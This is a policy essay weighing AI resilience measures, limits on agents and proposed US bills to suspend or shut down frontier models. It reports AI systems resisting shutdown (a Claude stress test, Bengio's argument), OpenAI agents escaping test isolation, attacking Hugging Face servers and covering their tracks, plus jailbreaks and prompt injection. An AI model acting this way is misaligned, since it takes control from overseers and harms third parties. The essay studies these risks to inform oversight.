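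This is a strong argument against relying on nonproliferation alone, but it doesn't show that delay is useless. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Even a three-month head start would be valuable if people spent it repairing hospital software, though without that work the hospitals would be just as vulnerable afterward.

### What they would do instead

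In cybersecurity, Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to use AI to attack the computer systems of hospitals, schools, power grids, small businesses and governments, with permission, so that the owners can fix the flaws this exposes. They would also extend bug bounties, payments to people who report security flaws, beyond technology companies' products.

In biosecurity, proponents want better screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers can catch requests for parts of dangerous pathogens. They would also track access to dangerous materials and use AI to assess the risks of new compounds. Trusted experts would try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences before terrorists do. Most of these measures would be useful even if an attacker did not use AI.

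Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little to build resilience. They call the policy response underwhelming and say the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures both sides of the debate support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company on his own authority.

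This admission is awkward because their preferred policy depends on the kind of policymaking that they say America does badly. A licensing office would also need competent staff, but even a mediocre one can block a release, whereas a hospital programme can't protect anyone without funding.

### The Morris worm

The history of computer security shows how long such defences can take to build. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes how Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program on 2 November 1988 that copied itself from machine to machine. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program overwhelm the computers it reached. Within hours it had infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet.

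A loose group of researchers and system administrators worked through the night to analyse the worm and stop it. Five days later, officials and experts met and agreed that somebody had to be in charge of such emergencies. This led to the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, announced five weeks after the worm. It had four part-time workers, some with no background in security.

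Building an international network took about 15 more years. Response teams had to agree on standards and, above all, learn to trust people they had never met. When the Melissa virus spread in 1999, large parts of the world were still outside the network. The Foundation concludes from this that governments should learn from accidents instead of reflexively prohibiting experiments, and that they should start now because they won't have 15 years to prepare for AI.

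The second lesson is hard to dispute. At the pace METR estimated in January, agents would be able to complete tasks nearly fifty times longer in two years. Defenders already have the teams and standards that the earlier effort produced, so they shouldn't need another 15 years. But incident disclosure by AI companies is still mostly voluntary, and somebody has to build trust between the companies and their potential victims.

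The first lesson depends on luck. Morris was careless rather than malicious, and his worm mostly wasted people's time. Learning from accidents works well if the early ones are mild, and Thierer recognises this condition by making an exception for irreversible harm.

### Resilience as a national advantage

Trump's argument about China treats AI as a race won by the first country to finish. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) replies that countries will accumulate the benefits of AI over many years and lose some of them to accidents, misuse and social disruption. He borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. A country that handles accidents better could eventually overtake one that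 developed advanced AI first.

Suppose the leading country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $90 billion to such incidents. A rival starts three years later with the same gains but 5% lower costs, the difference in Jackson's own illustration. The leader nets $10 billion a year and the rival $14.5 billion, so the rival's total net gains overtake the leader's within ten years of the leader's start. If incidents cost the leader only $10 billion a year, the rival would need more than five centuries to catch up. Resilience is a decisive advantage only if AI incidents turn out to be very costly, and the example also assumes that the leader can't use its head start to stay ahead.

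Jackson proposes precautions at every level of society. People could keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach. Companies could cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't turn one order into thousands. Power companies could stay able to run their systems without AI, and state officials could settle in advance whether they have the authority to disconnect a data centre during an emergency.

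Companies may not build enough resilience voluntarily. Jackson recalls a worry from the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a business would see little point in protecting itself if trouble could still reach it through a careless neighbour. Resilience may therefore need its own rules. Some of his measures, such as caps on orders, are themselves limits on what AI agents may do. He argues only that prevention won't be enough, and says he isn't arguing against it.

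### Capabilities that nobody foresaw

Thompson's deeper concern is that AI may start to improve itself. He writes that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A smarter model would still need real patients for a drug trial. Their reply is good for the economy but weaker for cyberattacks, where attackers face few such limits. If models became much better at finding software flaws over the course of a month, hospitals would have only about that long to prepare.

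Surprises are also a problem for government approval of models. Officials can test only for dangers they have thought of, whereas a hospital that can work without its computers is better off whatever makes them fail. A limited first release could help under either approach, because it would expose fewer people while developers discover what the model can do.

The AI Futures Project argues that ordinary defences would fail against a sufficiently capable AI. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence agency) and everyone else. A good password protects you from everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. Intelligence agencies know this, so they try to make sure their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The equivalent for AI is alignment, building systems that pursue what their developers and users intend.

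Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such an adversary to exist. They consider superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They would control AI systems by giving them access only to what they need, monitoring them, and stopping them automatically when they cross a safety threshold. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that controlling AI without alignment didn't seem particularly hard. The July attack is evidence against that, because OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them.

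They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They reject cost-benefit calculations like Jones's because nobody can ground a probability in past cases or a precise model, and they don't think a state should restrict people's freedom based on premises that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project compares this to the way some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as speculative in early 2020, when the virus was already spreading fast. The project is right that being unsure about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it didn't exist.

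Narayanan and Kapoor respond to uncertainty by preferring policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view is correct. Security testing for hospitals easily meets that standard, but their support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with it, because they acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government that changed its mind could stop only future releases.

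## The case for limiting what AI agents may do

Narayanan and Kapoor would control AI systems partly by giving them access only to what they need. Other researchers and some technology executives would build policy around such limits. They want businesses to use capable agents widely, but to let each agent reach only certain accounts, spend only limited sums, and take certain steps only after a person approves. These limits restrict what an agent may do, so they don't depend on keeping powerful models scarce.

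### A ban on full autonomy

The strictest version would rule out fully autonomous agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's answer. At the next three levels, the model chooses between branches that a programmer wrote, then how to use tools, then which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, beyond any limits that people set in advance.

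One argument for not letting agents write their own code is that developers can't foresee everything such agents might do. A developer who wrote every function an agent can use can block it from contacting outsiders, for example, but an agent that writes its own functions may find a way around the block.

To compare benefits and risks, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy and privacy. They judged that as autonomy grows, risks to privacy, safety and security grow too, but agents can become more helpful and efficient. Yet they conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit. This seems to conflict with the benefits they list, since an agent that can write a short script to reconcile two suppliers' price lists is more useful than one that can't.

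The definition is also a problem, because an agent that writes and runs code on a sealed computer with no internet connection is at the top level of the ranking even though it has not exceeded any limit. A ban that covers this agent also covers a large part of ordinary AI-assisted programming, and a ban that exempts it is in effect a requirement for good containment.

Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for keeping a person in charge of irreversible decisions, but it is little help in deciding whether an agent should be allowed to write code.

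### Why an agent is harder to supervise than an employee

More moderate proposals would allow autonomous agents but try to contain them. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the law and economics of people who act for others, such as brokers and employees. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user hasn't said which site to use, what to sell, or how aggressively to market it, so the agent has to decide.

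Human agents face the same gaps. The law expects them to interpret instructions reasonably, sometimes to ask when they are unsure, to tell the client what matters, and to put the client's interests first. Employers can also offer bonuses and threaten dismissal. Kolt argues that these incentives mostly fail with AI agents, which don't necessarily care about money. A developer could train an agent to care about its own wealth, but that would create the conflict of interest that the law tries to prevent. Bonuses also can't fix the many failures that come from incompetence.

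An agent may be disloyal to its user even if it has no goals of its own, because it may serve the interests of the company that built it. For example, it could use what it learns about the café owner to target her with advertising. One remedy Kolt considers is to presume that an agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions serve the user. Another is to train agents to be uncertain about what their users want, so that they ask more often.

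Both remedies depend on the agent behaving well. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that society also needs systems outside the agent. They compare training an agent to teaching people to drive, which doesn't remove the need for traffic lights, speed cameras and number plates.

### Permissions and spending caps

Permissions determine which tools, accounts and information an agent can use. The café's purchasing agent needs access to suppliers' websites and an order form, but not to the payroll. Narrow permissions limit the damage if someone hijacks the agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

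Whoever sets an agent's permissions has to predict what the job will require. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent gets stuck and the owner is tempted to give it access to everything. Permissions that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read the customer list and send email can leak the list.

Spending caps are simpler because they limit the possible loss to a known amount. Suppose the café chain has grown, and an agent now makes 1,000 payments a day, mostly refunds of a few dollars to customers who ordered through its app. The owner lets it pay up to $200 at a time and $5,000 a day without asking. Payments above $200 need her approval and don't count towards the daily total.

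The daily cap provides most of the protection. With only the $200 limit per payment, a hijacked agent could lose $200,000 in 1,000 payments. With both limits, it could lose at most $5,000 a day, apart from anything the owner approves by mistake. This holds however clever the agent is, as long as the bank enforces the caps and the agent can't change them.

The cap limits the loss per day, so it helps most if somebody notices the problem quickly. A month of undetected theft would cost $150,000. The cap also needs to cover all the owner's agents combined. Some agents can create others to help them, and ten helpers with their own $5,000 allowances could lose $50,000 a day. Kolt notes that human agents can usually appoint helpers only with the client's consent or in an emergency, which would be a sensible starting rule for AI agents.

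Spending limits don't prevent other kinds of harm, such as leaked data or damaged systems. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers in July, according to Gulf News' *Nadella wants humans in charge of an AI emergency brake*, and a spending limit would not have stopped them.

### Approval by a person

If 3% of the agent's payments exceed $200, the owner has 30 requests to judge each day. Two minutes is enough time to look up an order and perhaps call the customer, so judging all 30 takes an hour.

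Suppose she gets nervous and lowers the limit until 30% of payments need approval. She now has 300 requests to review in the same hour, so each gets 12 seconds. Suppose also that she catches 90% of bad payments when she has two minutes and 30% when she has 12 seconds, and that one in a hundred of the original 30 large payments is bad. She would then approve a large bad payment about every five days, up from about once every 33 days under the looser limit. She would catch some small mistakes that she never saw before, but she would approve seven times as many large ones.

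These catch rates are illustrative, but the direction is realistic. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore warnings that come too often or are too complicated, and cite research showing that people tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough. How a request is written also matters. "Pay $640 to Harbour Catering?" gives the owner almost nothing to judge by, but one that shows the order, the complaint and the customer's earlier refunds lets her spot a problem in seconds.

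### Identity and records

When an agent harms someone outside the business, the victim needs to know whom to hold responsible. Chan and colleagues propose identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and reveal it only for a purpose such as legal action.

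They would also give each running agent its own identifier. If an agent splits a harmful job among several helpers, or harms several businesses that each see only part of what happened, investigators could use the identifiers to connect the pieces.

Fraudsters won't volunteer their names, so identity binding works against them only if others refuse to deal with anonymous agents. Banks and shopping platforms could refuse, much as browsers warn people about websites without a secure connection. Such refusals would affect even an agent running on an open-weight model on someone's home computer, as long as it has to deal with the outside world. But criminals can steal identifiers, and a general loss of anonymity could expose whistleblowers and others with good reasons to hide their names.

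Certificates could give the other side more information, such as which tools an agent has or whether a person reviews its actions. But the history of website privacy seals is discouraging. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would carry the same risk unless somebody supervised the certifiers.

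Activity logs are useful only if the agent can't edit them. The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan* (2026) notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to cover their tracks. A log also can't prevent anything unless a person or program reads it in time. And a complete log of a busy agent contains a lot of private information about the people it deals with.

On 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI* reports that the task force threatened unspecified consequences. Companies can disclose only the incidents they know about, so the demand gives them a reason to keep good logs. The EU AI Act goes further by requiring monitoring, as Kolt notes.

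### Undoing an action and stopping an agent

Reversible transactions give people time to find mistakes. Banks can already void fraudulent payments, and a café could hold every refund for a day before sending it. The owner could then review a sample each evening instead of approving each one.

Reversing a transaction requires cooperation from whoever received the money or goods, and sellers may resist because they can't plan around orders that might be reversed. Some harms, such as a leaked secret or an injury, can't be reversed at all. Chan and colleagues add that easy reversal could make users and developers careless, because someone else would bear the losses from their mistakes. They suggest treating reversal like insurance, with a premium or a deductible.

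Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed an "emergency brake" for AI agents in a post on 10 October 2026. It would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. He argues that companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised and treat it as a possible insider threat. They should therefore keep the controls and records outside the model and not let any critical decision depend on a single model.

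The Straits Times quotes him saying that companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". The principle is sound, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in that arrangement because it sells infrastructure to companies that use AI. In a stress test described by Gulf News, Anthropic's Claude tried to prevent its shutdown. Anthropic's chief executive says this happens only under narrow conditions, but a shutdown control that works only if the model cooperates is a poor safeguard.

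Gulf News also points out that Nadella said little about who should be authorised to stop an agent. This matters because the café owner, the company that runs the agent and the developer may disagree about when to stop it. Whoever can stop the agent must also be watching it. A hijacked agent could make 25 payments of $200 within seconds, so the daily cap would stop the spending long before a person did. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause problems, for example if it has cancelled the old cup supplier but not yet ordered from the new one.

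Sometimes many agents need to be stopped at once. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites give agents a separate entrance, which they call an agent channel. If a malicious message started spreading from agent to agent, a website could close that entrance while people continued to use the normal one.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose law-following AI, in which developers would design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the user. This would protect other people from the agent's owner, whereas caps and permissions mainly protect the owner. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and analyses the proposal.

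The argument for limits comes from the law of agency. A bookkeeper who falsifies accounts on her employer's orders is still responsible for breaking the law, so she has a reason to refuse. If employers could avoid this check by using AI agents that always obey, they could profit from illegal acts while other people bore the harm. An AI agent that refuses to falsify accounts restores the check, even if the threat of prison has no effect on it.

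This requires an agent to know the law and apply it to messy facts. Some cases are easy, such as a request to create fake invoices. Others depend on what someone intended, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts like criminal intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI systems. An agent would be annoying if it refused whenever it had doubts, but it would provide little protection if it always gave its user the benefit of the doubt.

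Existing law also has gaps because legislators wrote it for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives the example of actions that are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. The café agent that asks four hundred suppliers for quotes breaks no law. Legislators would therefore still need to close these gaps even if agents followed the law. Law-following agents would also do little about a criminal who removes the refusals from an open-weight model, although other businesses could decline to deal with his agent.

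### A separate economy for agents

The limits above apply to particular agents and the businesses they deal with. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider what happens when huge numbers of agents trade with one another too fast for people to follow. They call the resulting set of markets a "sandbox economy" and ask whether somebody planned it and how easily events inside it affect the human economy.

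AI agents might trade in a planned and mostly sealed economy, such as a test market with its own currency. If businesses simply give agents access to their bank accounts, the result is an unplanned and open economy, which Tomašev and colleagues expect unless people act to prevent it. They worry most about a crash that spreads. Automated trading is thought to have caused the sudden collapse in share prices in the "flash crash" of 2010, and agents that buy goods and negotiate contracts could spread a similar shock to ordinary businesses.

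A separate currency could slow this down, because regulators could control how quickly agents exchange it for dollars. But completely separating the agents' economy from the real one would make them useless, since the café couldn't use them to buy cups. A more useful connection between the two economies would also let a crash spread more easily. And no company can create the separation alone, because a business whose agents accept only special credits would lose customers to one that accepts dollars.

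Tomašev and colleagues would use the new currency to share scarce resources fairly, based on an auction devised by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent would receive the same amount to bid for computing power, data, a place near the front of a queue and the like. Suppose two agents, with 100 credits each, want the same holiday flat. One user cares less about being near the beach, so her agent gives way in return for 30 credits and later spends them on something she wants more. The result is fair, in Dworkin's sense, if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own.

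Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that even with equal credits, a more capable agent may bid more skilfully, and that people without agents would need some other way to take part. The auction would also work better for resources that a public body or community can hand out, such as time on a university's computers, than for most of what people buy. The owner of a holiday flat, for example, will usually want money rather than credits.

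They would also use agent currencies to reward progress on public goals such as slowing climate change, in what they call mission economies. This would require a good measure of progress, because agents may find ways to collect the reward without doing the work.

To supervise all this, they propose three levels of oversight. AI systems would flag suspicious transactions, automated judges could freeze an account or payment while they gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Permanent records would let investigators check what happened. Agents could protect their users' privacy with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a fact without revealing anything else. The café's agent could prove that it could pay for an order without revealing its budget, which a supplier would otherwise use to raise the price.

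Nobody yet knows how these parts would work together, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend small trials first, such as having agents manage a campus's electricity or a city's delivery vehicles.

### Whether limits defeat the purpose of delegation

Kolt argues that relying too heavily on human oversight is impractical and undermines the reason for having agents. If an agent is better than people at a job, its human supervisors may also be unable to tell whether it has done the job well.

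The refund example suggests that approvals often take little time. Checking all 1,000 payments by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 33 hours. With the $200 limit, the owner spends one hour. Even if she sent 300 payments for review and hired enough help to check them properly, the work would take ten hours. The objection is much stronger when an agent must act quickly, such as when it has seconds to accept an offer, or when nearly every step is consequential.

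Approvals also take more of the owner's time than any other kind of limit, while permissions and caps take almost none once they are set up. She can save her attention for actions that are hard to reverse, whatever their price. A $90 agreement to buy from one supplier for five years deserves more thought than a $640 refund that she can cancel tomorrow.

AI systems could also do some of the checking. They already help people find flaws in software, and they can review hundreds of requests without getting bored. But Kolt notes that a supervising agent can fail in the same ways as the agent it supervises, and a trick that fools one may fool both. Using a different model for the supervisor, as Nadella's advice implies, should reduce that risk but not eliminate it. Chan and colleagues add that better monitoring requires more computing power, so companies may be tempted to use a cheaper monitor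 that misses things.

Companies may also fail to offer limits that their customers would want. An AI company that earns money from purchases or advertising has little reason to help users restrict either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction by the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni that society would reject autonomous agents unless there were credible ways to make them safe, and notes that this hasn't happened.

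Customers will probably get spending caps even if no rule requires them. Identity checks and refusals to break the law are less likely to become common without a rule, because they mostly protect people who aren't paying for the agent. The case for compulsory limits is therefore strongest for those two.

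## The case for government power over the most capable models

Spending caps and approval steps protect people only if the company running an agent sets them up well. OpenAI's controls didn't stop its own agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. Some people conclude that someone outside the company must be able to inspect the most capable models and, if necessary, stop them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues explain how people could lose control of AI agents. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for getting results. The reward never captures everything the developer wants, so an agent may learn to pursue a slightly different goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off, so a capable agent may resist shutdown or hide what it is doing even though nobody trained it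 to. People can correct a weak agent that behaves like this, but if the agent is more capable than its supervisors, they might permanently lose control of it.

Bengio and colleagues would rather build AI that has no goals of its own. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It could also estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action when the risk is too high. But companies already earn money from agents, and it isn't clear that Scientist AI could compete with those agents.

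A developer may also take risks that are good for the company and bad for everyone else. Suppose it would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, but the early release carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the public $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so waiting is better for society. But if the company is worth $100 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion and it does better by releasing early. A lawsuit afterwards could recover at most $100 billion from the company, and no payment could reverse any deaths.

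This is a good argument for government power to stop models, but it doesn't show that any particular government should be trusted with that power. Officials might miss dangerous models, stop harmless ones, or punish companies they dislike. The argument also implies that the power should cover models a company uses only internally, such as those OpenAI was testing in July.

### Laws already on the books

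Three American states have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois has SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of a federal bill (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the three laws as "closely related". California can fine a company that fails to publish or report, but SB 53 doesn't let officials stop a model because they think it is dangerous.

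The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, require a developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model or make the developer withdraw it from the European market. These powers cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bill. The Commission can use them without showing that a certain number of people might die. But withdrawing a model from the European market wouldn't stop its developer from running it in California.

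The Act's rules for AI products are a poor fit for agents, because legislators drafted them before highly capable agents existed. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, identify problems in five areas:

- **Performance.** The Act measures accuracy against a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct answer.
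- **Misuse.** Model developers have to address misuse, but companies that build agents on those models face only general cybersecurity requirements. The attacks listed in the Act don't include instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads.
- **Privacy.** The Act assumes that a company collects data at a definite time for a definite purpose, but an agent keeps gathering information as it works and carries it from one task to another.
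- **Equity.** The Act does little about the advantage that better agents give to richer users. Its assessments of effects on people's rights leave out many private uses, such as hiring, and happen only periodically.
- **Oversight.** Article 14 requires a stop button and treats stopping as simple. An agent that places orders and moves money may have done things that nobody can undo, and there may be no safe state to return to.

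The oversight problem is the hardest to fix by rewriting the rules, because agents act quickly and some of their actions can't be undone. Gardhouse and Oueslati say that meaningful control requires technical systems such as automatic logs and programs that detect unusual behaviour, whereas the Act relies mostly on human attention. They want the EU's technical standards to cover agents explicitly, and they want guidance on who is responsible when several agents together cause harm even though no single model's output was harmful. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI products until at least December 2027, so there is still time to write such standards.

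### Stopping models without a statute

Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how the Trump administration forced two models offline that month without any law written for the purpose. Early in June, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. About two weeks later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) in Anthropic's Fable 5.

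Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow flaw didn't justify such a broad cutoff. The administration then imposed export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic couldn't identify foreign users or its own foreign employees in real time, so it removed public access to both models worldwide, including for Americans.

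Nobody had settled in advance what Anthropic would have to do to get the models back. White House officials first demanded that Anthropic guarantee its safeguards could not be bypassed on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reconsider. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak.

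Legion LegalTech, a firm with developers in Canada, sued the government over the controls. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Dean Ball, who was the main author of Trump's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the rules for getting approval kept changing and that even the administration didn't know what they were.

The jailbreak may have been dangerous, and the episode shows that a government can get a model offline quickly when a company runs it on its own servers. But the government acted on predicted harm, burdened honest customers, and bypassed Congress, which are the three marks of what Narayanan and Kapoor call an extraordinary intervention. Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations at the White House's request. Compliance was voluntary, but the request was hard to refuse after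 what had happened to Anthropic.

In October, the Super Intelligence Force made a much less intrusive demand, that companies disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. Disclosure is a small burden compared with losing a product, and it helps other companies defend themselves. But because the task force threatened unspecified consequences, a company can't tell what would happen if its report were late or incomplete. It might report every trivial fault, or ask officials privately what they want. Trump can also drop the demand at any time.

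### What the American bills would change

Several proposals would put such powers into law. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. Anthropic has been promoting its own draft, which CNA describes in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems.

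| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in property damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control | An incident that has already happened, such as a model sabotaging its shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or costs $100 million |
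| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Evidence | A preliminary determination for the first 45 days, then a written finding that states the facts | Enough to persuade the judge | A determination that the incident occurred |
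| Possible orders | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Suspend the model | Anything proportionate, from suspending one account to a full shutdown |
| State laws displaced | Duties on developers to disclose information, undergo audits or report incidents, where these concern catastrophic risk | Some state laws, including California's | Only open-records laws, for information that companies submit |

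The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft allow the government to act before any harm occurs, but only against a potential catastrophe. The Kill Switch Act applies only after an incident has happened, though it covers much smaller incidents, including some in which nobody gets hurt.

#### Whether the thresholds are too high

Truthout's complaint that Anthropic's draft tolerates too much harm also applies to the FRONTIER Act. If the fraudster with the fake cup invoices took $500 from each of ten thousand cafés, he would make $5 million, far below the bill's financial threshold of $1 billion. The bill also doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage, so AI agents could cause a stock market crash that cost investors a trillion dollars without meeting that threshold.

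Critics also object that companies would have to report problems the government could not act on. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if no harm resulted, but that the government could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

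The wording may be more permissive than these critics assume. The thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion refer to harm that might happen, so the government could act before it occurs. The FRONTIER Act also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, and sets no minimum probability. One Commerce Secretary could argue that a model that broke into one company during a test might break into a power grid next, while another, more reluctant to use the power, could decide that the same model posed no imminent risk. This vagueness is a bigger problem than the size of the thresholds, because it leaves so much to one official. A power to order smaller fixes on weaker evidence would reduce the pressure to stretch the definition.

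#### Whether to require a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary normally has to give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too urgent. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. Before a judge considered the evidence, the Secretary could therefore keep a model offline for more than twice as long as the June controls lasted.

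A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times with a new finding for each renewal. A court can overturn it if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, a standard that gives the Secretary considerable leeway. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately break the order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would still have made the June episode fairer. The Secretary would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. It would also be the only basis on which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A president could get around this by giving another reason, such as keeping a technology away from China.

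Anthropic's draft protects companies better, because Commerce would have to convince a judge before suspending a model. It would also bar every other department from suspending one. Anthropic has an interest in both rules, since the Pentagon banned it in February and the June controls took its best models offline for nearly three weeks. But that doesn't make the rules wrong, and the FRONTIER Act contains a similar restriction on other officials. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

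Involving a judge takes time, and if a model were helping someone release a pathogen, even two days could be too long. A better compromise would let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge to confirm the order within a few days. This would keep the FRONTIER Act's speed without leaving a company shut down for weeks on one official's preliminary view.

#### What a kill switch would miss

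The AI Kill Switch Act is more precise about how to stop a model. Companies would have to be able to cut off particular users, stop the model from running, or shut it down completely. The Homeland Security Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing a model down or switching its customers to an earlier version. The milder steps matter because a sudden shutdown could harm a hospital or power company that depends on the model.

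However, the bill might not have covered the July attack. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in one of OpenAI's tests. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers, but nobody should have to settle that question during an emergency. The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out new models and those a company uses only internally. The Homeland Security Secretary could extend coverage by regulation, but the bill doesn't give him the same power over the exclusion for tests.

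The government could not use either bill to recall an open-weight model once people had copied it. A FRONTIER Act order would cover altered versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It probably would not bind a stranger running a copy at home, so the government would have to act before the developer published the model.

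#### A permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. The ban would apply to anything that met the definition of superintelligence, so officials wouldn't have to show that a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

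Much therefore depends on the definition. It covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured computer systems without authorisation.

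Some existing models arguably meet those two criteria. METR's researchers think AI has roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If either ability were enough, the bill would ban much of today's frontier AI, including products that companies already sell and models that defenders use to find flaws in their own software. Supporters may welcome that. A narrower definition would avoid it, but would also make it harder to tell when a developer had violated the ban.

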